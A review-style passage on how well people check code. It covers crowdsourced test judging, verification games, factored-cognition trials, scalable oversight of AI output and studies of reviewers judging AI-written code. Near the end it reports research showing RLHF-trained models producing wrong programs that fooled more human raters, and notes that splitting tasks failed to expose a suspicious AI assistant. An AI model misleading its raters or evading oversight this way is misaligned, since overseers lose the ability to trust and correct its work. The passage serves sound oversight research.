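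Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the test and could open the documentation for each function it used, but they could not see the program's own code. For each expected result, they could mark it as right, mark it as wrong and give the correct result, say that the documentation was not enough to decide, or say that the check should be removed.

The tests were Java code, so this design removes only the need to read the program under review. When anyone could take part, workers gave the correct answer 38% of the time and spotted only 20% of the wrong expected results, fewer than the 25% they would have spotted by picking one of the four options at random. The researchers then required workers to take an entry test in which they judged three short Java tests.

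Pastore and colleagues gave two sets of tasks to the workers who passed. The simple set had 50 expected results, 23 of them wrong, from tests of a well-documented Java class with planted faults. The hard set had only seven expected results, from tests of real faults in two libraries with more complex documentation. Twenty workers judged each test. The paper's counts imply a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 8% on the simple set, and 78% and 38% on the hard set.

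The next table shows what happened when a verdict required at least 60% of workers to choose the same option.

| Set and number of workers | Correct verdict | No verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 5 workers | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Simple, 20 workers | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Hard, 5 workers | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Hard, 20 workers | 57% | 14% | 29% |

Adding workers eliminated the wrong verdicts on the simple set but hardly helped on the hard set, where two of the seven verdicts stayed wrong. In one hard case, the documentation led workers to expect that a table created with the number 174 would have a capacity of 174. The correct capacity was 3, as the test specified. Workers can therefore make the same mistake even when they are asked about behaviour instead of code.

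When workers spotted a wrong result, the correction they supplied was right 87% of the time on the simple set and 95% on the hard set, so a flag usually came with a usable test. Each worker received 15 to 20 cents per test. The entry test slowed the work. Five answers took a median of 4 days and fifteen took 26 days, whereas twenty answers from unscreened workers had taken 4 hours.

The method also depends on the tests revealing the fault. The researchers planted 59 faults, one at a time, in the simple class, and EvoSuite's tests revealed 37 of them. Some of the other 22 changes may have had no effect on behaviour. The workers could not have noticed any that did, because no question showed them a wrong result.

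### Puzzles that a computer checks

In *Verification Games*, Dietl, Dietzel and colleagues (2012) tried to remove the need to judge correctness. Their game Pipe Jam turns a Java program into a network of pipes. One version checks for places where the program could use a null value as if it were real data. Each pipe stands for a variable, and is wide if the variable may be null and narrow if it never is. Large balls stand for null values and get stuck in narrow pipes. Some pipes must stay narrow because the code needs the variable to hold real data. The player sets the widths of the other pipes so that no ball gets stuck.

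The widths players choose translate into statements about the program, such as "this variable is never null". Software called a type checker then tests these statements against the code and accepts or rejects them. Because the checker rejects wrong solutions, a careless player can only waste time, and one successful player is enough, with no need to combine votes.

Some levels have no solution, either because the program has a fault or because it is sound but the checker cannot prove it. Players can then place a "buzzsaw", which shrinks any ball that passes it. Each buzzsaw stands for an unproved assumption and marks a place where there may be a fault, so an expert still has to look at the code there and decide whether the assumption is safe.

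Dietl and colleagues conceded that a computer can quickly solve any level that needs no buzzsaws. They hoped that people would be better than software at deciding where to put buzzsaws, but had not tested this.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a larger programme of such games. The University of Washington's *Verification Games* (2016), the final report on its part of the programme, describes four proofs about Hadoop-common, a program of 100,000 lines. Experts did two by hand, software did one without the game, and players contributed to one. The proof that players contributed to showed that attackers cannot insert their own commands into those the program sends to the operating system. The team had already proved this by hand, and had found and fixed faults while doing so.

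The team also measured how much expert time the game saves. Two developers each prepared a 46,224-line program for a proof that it contained no built-in passwords. Starting from scratch took one developer 45 minutes, including 38 of manual work, while starting from the players' results took the other 4 minutes, including 1 of manual work. These times exclude the hours of play and the work of labelling outside libraries, which is needed either way. The result is encouraging, but one program and one developer per approach are too few for a reliable estimate of the savings. The University of Washington team considered it impractical to remove the expert entirely.

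A second game in the programme, StormBound, left more of the work unfinished. Its 10,650 players looked for patterns in data from about 300,000 lines of code, according to *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification* by Dean, Guarino and colleagues. Automated tools could complete 19% of the verification work at the start, and improvements to the tools added 15 percentage points. The players added another 15 points, which left about half the work undone after 2,919 hours of play. The completed part covered properties only in isolation, not across the whole program.

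How useful a machine-checked answer is depends on the property checked. A proof that the ticket function never uses a null value does not show what a 65-year-old pays. A checker could test the price too if somebody wrote the price list as a formal rule, but a person would then have to confirm that the rule matched what the museum intended.

### Newer systems for AI-written code

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, also writes that only the user can say whether a formal specification is right. He describes TiCoder, which, like APEL, looks for inputs on which AI-written versions of a program give different results. It shows the user an input and a result, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".

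One request was to find the elements that two lists share. A user might accept [2, 3] as the result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but reject [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. These answers show that the user doesn't want repeats in the result. In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study doesn't show whether lay people would benefit as much.

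APEL's way of choosing questions is also still in use. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose which clarifying question to ask a user about a database request.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) objects that examples cover only a sample of a program's behaviour. In data analysis, a person may also be unable to tell from the output whether a statistic is right. The paper's system translates code into structured English, using mostly fixed rules, and asks the user about lines that may not match the request. On two sets of programming tasks, it raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the setting, and outperformed TiCoder.

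Before building it, they studied 394 faults in code by two AI models. Two experienced programmers judged that 325 of them (82%) were visible in the English version. Of these visible faults, 44% for one model and 47% for the other arose because the request had left something open, such as whether to report an error or quietly return a substitute value. Hired raters can't settle such questions by voting, because only the person who made the request knows what they wanted.

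Lay people can miss faults even when the explanation is in plain English. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals explanations of AI-written data analyses and warned them that mistakes were common. The participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and some said they wanted concrete data instead of abstract measures of accuracy.

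In one task, the AI model was supposed to consider prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Eight of nine noticed in a second survey, which split the explanation into separate steps. Splitting had little effect on most other flaws, so it seems to help mainly when each step is easy to compare with the request.

### What questions about behaviour miss

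Suppose again that children under 3 get in free, and that all three versions of the ticket function charge them 10 euros. Because the versions agree on the price for a two-year-old, APEL would not show raters that case, and the fault would stay hidden however many raters took part. For 12% of the requests in the SPIDER study, none of the 16 candidates was right. The "none of the above" option helps only if the candidates happen to disagree on an input that triggers the shared fault.

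Candidates written by several AI models might disagree more, unless the models misread the request in the same way. A requester can also take inputs from the specification instead of from disagreements, and ask about an age on either side of every limit in the price list. Those ages would include the two-year-old, if the price list mentions the free tickets.

The most revealing inputs are often strange. APEL's software could produce a database in which the United States was in Asia, or in which people's ages didn't match their birthdays, and such data confused raters. The researchers reduced the problem by reusing values from real databases, though this made the questions somewhat less informative. Other questions were tedious, such as one that required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Some requests were vague, so a student asked to count Kyle's friends could not know what to do when the database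 contained two Kyles.

Someone also has to run the code before anyone can be asked about its result. This is easy for a database query or a ticket price calculation, but a few lines from the middle of a large program may not run on their own. Zhong and colleagues tested APEL only on database queries and, in simulation, on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text.

Running the whole program can expose faults between its parts, though. If the ticket function receives a year of birth instead of an age, an adult born in 1996 will pay 12 euros, because 1996 is greater than 65. A rater who sees that price for a 30-year-old will know something is wrong.

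Some faults don't change the visible result. In the registration experiment by Braz and colleagues, the program created accounts normally but protected passwords with MD5, a weak hash. Every rater asked whether registration worked would truthfully answer "yes".

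## Splitting a judgement that no one rater can make whole

A rater can judge one condition in a program, or one ticket price, but whoever decides whether to release the program must judge whether all of it does what it should. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can build a hard judgement like this out of small ones, even if each person sees only a part.

Factored cognition is stricter than ordinary division of labour because each subtask must be self-contained. An engineer who designs a car's battery knows that it is for a car, but someone could solve one piece of a factored physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. If a piece is still too hard, someone splits it again.

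The hypothesis matters for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that is too long or too hard for the supervisor to check directly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that condenses the opinions of 1,000 people into one statement, where it is hard to tell whether the system made some of them up. One possible remedy is to keep splitting the task until each piece is small enough for a person to oversee reliably. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

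### Ten minutes per programmer

The research non-profit Ought ran some of the few tests of factored cognition with people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a trial from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to a new player who had seen none of the work.

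In 48 hours of work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Together, the relay players spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, but this time was spread unevenly, and 15 problems got five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans warn that they made no rigorous comparison with solo work, and that players might improve with practice.

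The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. When the last player finished, the code still had a one-line fault that wrongly set the entry for a number's first digit to "false". The players could program and could see all the code, but ten minutes each was too short to understand it well enough to find the fault. Nobody had asked them whether that line was right. Asking them this, and telling them what the line should do, might have worked better.

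One participant, commenting on the post, recalled opening ten pages of notes and needing the full ten minutes to read them. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

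In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) replaced the chain with a tree whose parts people could judge separately. The task was to decide, without reading the review, whether a claim about a Roger Ebert film review was true.

1. An expert, meaning an Ought employee who had read the whole review, wrote a true or false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review.
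3. Another expert added quotes that counted against the claim or its subclaims.
4. Each rater saw one step, either a subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely it was to hold.
5. The researchers accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Step 5 is a "weakest-link" rule. It suits code review, since one faulty fragment is enough to make a program faulty.

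The analysis covered 49 claims, 25 of them false. The full trees had 4.2 steps on average, and each step got about 7.5 ratings. Raters who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, did no better than chance at judging whether it was true.

If we treat a false claim as equivalent to a faulty program, the first column of results gives the hit rate and the second gives the false-alarm rate. The last row is calculated from the precision and recall that Ought published.

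| A step passes if | False claims rejected, of 25 | True claims rejected, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| its lowest rating is above about 23% | 24 (96%) | 14 (58%) |
| three quarters of its ratings are above about 50% | 16 (64%) | 12 (50%) |
| its median rating is above 75% | 21 (84%) | 18 (75%) |

The rule in the top row caught nearly every false claim, but Ought chose it after seeing the data, and few other settings did well. The other two rules barely separated false claims from true ones.

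Raters disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Even false claims usually got an average rating above 50%. The best rule therefore rejected a claim if any one rater objected strongly. Accepting any single objection would similarly have caught more of the security faults in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. But the rule also rejected more than half of the true claims, because each tree got about 32 ratings and one harsh rating was enough to reject it.

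Some errors occurred because the pieces left out context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. This seemed to fit the quotes, in which the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate, but these clues were scattered through the review and would not fit into a 200-character quote.

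Raters also failed to notice missing evidence. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic approach to history. In a closer analysis, Ought counted nine claims that were wrongly accepted under the middle rule in the table, and raters had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. Missing code may cause the same problem, as the missing condition J6 did in the Java experiment.

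Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of this rule's twelve rejections of true claims. Splitting a judgement therefore still requires someone who understands the whole, and that person's mistakes affect every rater. More splitting brought no clear benefit. The full trees classified 69% of claims correctly, compared with 65% for a simpler version with quotes directly under the main claim.

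### When an AI model does the splitting

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, instead had an AI model, GPT-5-mini, split each question into about nine subtasks and answer them. Lay people recruited online also answered the subtasks where the model's stated confidence was below 80%, which were about one in five. The model then combined all the answers into one. The researchers tried this only on questions that the model was unsure about.

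Splitting worked best on questions that required looking up several facts and combining them. People answered 45% of these correctly on their own and 55% with subtasks, while the model alone answered 30% correctly. Accuracy on questions about long stories rose from 38% to 63%, but the model answered nearly all of those subtasks and would have scored 63% without any people, so the gain is weak evidence about human raters. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, though there were at most 14 such questions. Across all 122 test questions, individual accuracy was about 26% with subtasks and 28% without.

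Splitting did not help people detect deception. Raters had to judge, for example, whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into subtasks about gardening advice, none of which covered the assistant's behaviour, so raters could answer every subtask correctly without getting any closer to the right verdict. The museum ticket questions have the same weakness, since none of them covers free entry for children under 3.

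### Splitting the user's intent

Small questions can also help establish what a program should do before anyone writes it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues built a system that turns a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website, into a detailed requirements document.

An AI model first arranges the open decisions in a tree, with branches such as core functions and business rules. At each end point, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the answers and uses them to revise the rest of the tree before moving on. For the museum, one question might be whether a visitor who is exactly 65 pays the senior price.

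The researchers started from 37 real websites and had AI models write a target document for each. They then measured the share of the target's requirements that the new document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues advertise a 54% improvement, which is the tree's relative gain over free conversation with Gemini. That comparison is weak because free conversation with Gemini did worse than asking no questions. With Claude, the tree was only two percentage points better than asking no questions.

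The study also provides little evidence about real non-experts. An AI model simulated the user in these tests, and another scored the documents in place of a human expert. The simulated user gave the same answer as human annotators 68% of the time. The researchers hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as this person made more decisions. Human judges scored some of the finished websites and also rated those built with the tree more highly.

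For the core functions, limiting users to simple choices improved the score by 4.7%, while carrying their earlier answers forward improved it by 11.7%. This bears directly on factored cognition, because the questions worked better when they were not self-contained. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that an early misunderstanding can spread to everything that follows.

This method splits up the user's intent, and the non-expert never inspects any code. A document that says 65-year-olds pay 12 euros gives raters the rule they need to judge line 5 of the ticket function, but somebody still has to check whether line 5 follows that rule.

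### Subtasks on which experts disagree

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that splitting a judgement always produces questions people can answer. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), is about using AI agents to research how to make future AI systems safe. People would have to use this research to judge whether the next system was secretly pursuing its own goals.

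Most scalable oversight protocols assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But one subtask here might be to decide how much an experiment on a specially built model shows about the next system. Experts may disagree about that, and separating the subtask from the others doesn't make it easier. Combining the answers is also difficult, because they may depend on the same assumption. Ten papers that rely on one theory of how AI agents behave could all be wrong if the theory is wrong, just as raters can share a misunderstanding.

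Code review is partly an easier case. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among the "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. Experts would agree, for example, on whether `age > 65` includes a 65-year-old. Whether a program asks visitors for more personal information than it needs is closer to a matter of judgement, and a majority vote would only identify the more common opinion.

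Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They leave open how often this is true in safety research. But when a verdict depends on every subtask, making each one easier to judge is not enough, because small error rates add up.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a verdict requires 20 steps, and raters judge each step correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judgements are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reviewer who judged the whole correctly 60% of the time would do better, even though each step is much easier. Matching that reviewer would require 97.5% accuracy on each step, and getting all 20 right 95% of the time would require 99.7%.

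Asking several raters about each step and taking the majority answer can make up the difference:

| Raters per step | Each step right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% |

These figures depend on raters erring independently on every step. If 60% of raters get the same step wrong, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 31% with five raters per step and falls to 17% with 21 raters.

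Errors on different steps may also be related. If they always occurred together, all 20 judgements would be right 95% of the time. If no two ever occurred together, each step could fail in a different 5% of cases, and every verdict would contain a mistake.

Under the weakest-link rule, raters' mistakes mainly affect sound programs. If raters flagged 95% of faulty fragments and 5% of sound ones, they would flag at least one fragment in 64% of sound 20-fragment programs and in 98% of those with a single faulty fragment, though sometimes the wrong one. A programmer who looks at each flagged fragment can tolerate this, since a sound program would produce only about one false alarm on average. Mistakes do more harm when later steps build on earlier ones, as in the relay, because the next person may accept a wrong result as correct.

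Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks is better than one large one. A person tests a claim made by an AI model and accepts it only if every check passes. Each extra check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If every check is equally reliable, the bounds are:

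```
chance of accepting a false claim  ≤  (1 − c × (1 − q))^n
chance of accepting a true claim   ≥  (a × c)^n
```

Here n is the number of checks, c is the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, q is the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and a is the chance that the model supplies adequate evidence for a true claim. The bounds require c, q and a to hold whatever happened in earlier checks, but they do not require errors to be independent. In one example, c starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each check, q is 20% and a is 100%. Any number of checks from two to eleven then keeps wrong acceptances below 10% and wrong rejections below 20%.

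Zhang and colleagues also compare two ways to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person could redo the whole multiplication or do five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. For the same total effort, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and at most 3.3% with the five tests, though the tests are slightly more likely to reject a correct product. These figures rest on assumed human error rates, not an experiment, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding, its 6.2% limit would drop to 3.4%.

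The random tests work because a wrong number anywhere in the product has a good chance of making each test fail. A question about one code fragment doesn't check the rest of the program in this way. A question about lines 7–8 of the ticket function cannot reveal the fault in line 5, and if only one of 1,000 fragments is faulty, a question about a randomly chosen fragment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on it. A requester who wants a verdict on the whole program therefore has to ask about every fragment, and will still miss any fault that no single fragment shows.

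## How people fare when they check AI-written code

People often miss silent defects in AI-written code, and they are usually confident when they do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks, such as adding up a member's charges, with code written by an AI agent. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed automatic checks, and in two it contained a silent defect that the researchers had planted. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality.

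Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases that had one (39%). The total excludes the last task for one participant, who did not attempt it.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the defect did not affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
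| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after testing the relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in some other way | 2 |

Nearly all participants checked something, and in 65 cases they did more than run the automatic checks, but in only 40 did they test something specific to the task. In the rest, they mostly reran the example they had received or told the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

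Of the 43 failures, 34 happened before the participant had seen any evidence of the defect. A microtask could help here, because the rater would be asked about a particular requirement. It would help less in the five cases where people saw the wrong output but did not realise it was wrong, unless it also included the right output. A rater only has to flag the fault, so the four people who found a defect but couldn't fix it would count as successes, giving a hit rate of 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people objected to correct code, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

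### Practice, confidence and experience

The participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had fared, and then did three more. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. The share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, which probably isn't chance (p = 0.005). It's less clear that they checked more often, because the share of cases with a task-relevant check rose from 50.0% to 62.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.17). Every participant got the feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

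A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a requester might keep raters alert by mixing in questions about obvious faults and telling raters afterwards what they missed.

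Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so weighting votes by confidence would achieve little. Time was more informative, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more informative, but only relative to their usual rating. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A requester could use thoroughness ratings to weight a rater's answers only after collecting enough of them to know that rater's usual rating.

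Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact percentages are unreliable because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Years of experience poorly predicted performance in the 2016 Java experiment and the Berkeley security reviews, but the reviewers in those studies could all program reasonably well, whereas some participants in this one could write only simple scripts. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

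### Some defects are much harder to see than others

The share of people who caught each of the six silent defects varied greatly. The last two columns of the table show the results of the voting formulas at these rates, assuming five independent raters checked each defect.

| Silent defect | Caught by | Majority of 5 | Any 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats classes as overlapping when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 1% | 35% |
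| Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 10% | 76% |
| Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 21% | 87% |
| Keeps the first waiting-list request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 42% | 95% |
| Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again after merging them | 6 of 12 | 50% | 97% |
| Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 90% | over 99% |

One person would catch 2.4 of the six defects on average. A majority vote among five people would catch slightly fewer, 2.1, because most people missed most of the defects. Flagging the code if even one of the five objected would catch 4.9, but the number of false alarms is unknown.

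The hardest defect for participants was a "<=" that should be "<", almost the same mistake as in line 5 of the ticket function. Anyone who asked whether a class ending at 10:00 overlaps with one starting at 10:00 would probably have found it. Eleven of the twelve participants either did not ask this or did not use the answer to fix the defect. Twelve people per defect is a small sample, but the gap between 1 in 12 and 9 in 12 is too wide to be chance.

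### What reviewers say they do

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 65% said they start out trusting AI-written changes less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them.

| Reported practice | Human-written | AI-written |
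|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and makes a note of the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrites part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers reported using different methods to check AI-written logic, but not more of them. They said they run or inspect tests more often, yet fewer of them accept passing tests as enough, which is sensible if the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests.

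The survey records what people say and doesn't measure how many faults they find. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did no more than a general check in 29 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, although they all knew that an AI agent had written the code. The survey's respondents were mostly experienced developers, while the experiment's participants were mostly intermediate programmers doing tasks with nothing at stake. Even so, a reviewer who sincerely believes they have reasoned through every critical case may have missed the one that exposes the fault.

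Of 158 respondents who gave reasons why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% said that the code misses project context and unwritten constraints, which was the most common reason. Showing a rater only a fragment would make this problem worse. Another 27% complained about the size and number of the changes, and splitting the review might ease this.

The evidence is less clear on whether knowing who wrote the code changes a reviewer's verdict. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two repairs for a security fault. AI models had written both, but after participants chose, the researchers told them that a person had written one. Some switched to the supposedly human repair, though most ignored the information. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment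 by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was complex, which gives some support for reviewing code in small fragments.

### One question at a time

If people don't ask the right question, a requester could ask it for them. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested something close to this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true and stops the program if it isn't. Each question showed a short function, a description of what it does and one assertion about its result. The programmers received $12 for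 ten questions and typically took about two minutes to answer each one.

They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If an incorrect assertion counts as a fault, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which is only slightly better than chance. Each "yes, there is a fault" answer less than doubles the odds of a fault. In the earlier example, where the rates were 60% and 20%, it tripled them.

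The errors were also concentrated on particular questions. For a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats, the incorrect assertion kept any repeats from the first list, so the expected result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] was [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. For another function, 82% rejected a correct assertion. No voting threshold gets both right, because one low enough to flag the first assertion would also flag the second. Kaufman and Murali chose these two because they were extreme, and only about 14 people judged each assertion, but asking small questions evidently doesn't guarantee that people's errors are independent.

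Programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted their accuracy. They spent longer on the incorrect assertions they caught (123 seconds) than on those they accepted (97 seconds). Adding a plain English explanation did not improve their accuracy. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required led to less accurate answers than complete ones, and made people more confident than having no explanation.

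Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five of the functions. They did best when they could compare an assertion with the description piece by piece. One spotted that an assertion omitted the requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers, so people can notice missing code when the requirement is in front of them. Intuition was much less reliable, since seven of the twelve answers that drew on it were wrong. These results suggest writing questions that ask people to compare one stated requirement with one piece of code, as the ticket questions do.

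The experiment is a fairly hard test of the idea because assertions pack a lot of logic into one line, often more than ordinary code does. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models may make different mistakes.

In the study by Virk and Liu, marketing and sales staff who couldn't program read explanations of AI-written data analyses. Many flaws came up in only one person's answer, so a majority vote would have discarded them. All ten participants missed some of the flaws that could lead to a bad business decision, despite being offered a $6 bonus for finishing in the top three. They were better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones. For example, nobody suggested useful variables that the AI model had left out.

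### A trial that split AI-written programs

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the published trial on AI-written code closest to the full proposal. The trial used 30 difficult programming problems that GPT-4 had answered with faulty programs. An AI model reorganised each program into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask, without changing the program's results on the test cases. Thirty programmers tried to repair the programs.

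| Programs fully repaired, of 30 | Original program | Split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 (30%) | 19 (63%) |
| Experts | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) |

Non-experts working with the split programs did slightly better than experts working with the originals. They also reached a given level of quality in 12 minutes instead of 40. The 19 non-experts still had some programming skill, since they could solve medium-level problems on a well-known practice site, though rarely the hard ones. Six of the 11 experts had won medals in programming olympiads.

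How well people do depends on how the program is split. The researchers also tried a mechanical method that turns every condition and loop into its own function, much as the 2016 Java experiment generated a question for each one. People did worse with it than with splits from an AI model that had learned from earlier repair attempts. They also could not tell in advance which of two splits would be more useful. They guessed right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

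One benefit of splitting a program depended on reviewers seeing all the pieces. A program had separate functions for two special cases, and people who saw them side by side quickly realised that a third special case was missing. Someone who saw only one function would have had no reason to think of it. A requester might get the same benefit by asking one extra question per program, such as "Here is a list of the special cases this program handles. Is any missing?"

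The trial shows that splitting can help people understand AI-written code. But participants tried to repair programs they knew were faulty, so the trial didn't measure how well people detect faults or how often they raise false alarms. Each person also worked on a whole program and had examples of the correct results. Splitting made little difference to the easier problems, which people could repair in under 25 minutes anyway.

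### Code trained to win approval

AI-written code also differs from human code because developers often train the models that write it on people's judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, training may reward both.

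Some of the same researchers tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged whether programs written by a small AI model were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The model wrote some of the programs before training and others after, and the students did not know which were which.

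| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Raters' approval of the model's programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The raters spent slightly more time on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes than before.

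The researchers trained the model on a stand-in for the students' approval. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest of about 34 tests for a problem. This stand-in predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of a rater's tests. The wrong programs written after training also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied on tests instead. They contained fewer of the obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, that raters tended to look for first. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct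 programs, it improved and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published a serious criticism of this experiment in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, after examining its code. In a parallel experiment, where the model answered questions about long stories, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the stories at all. When the three researchers fixed these problems and used a newer AI model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

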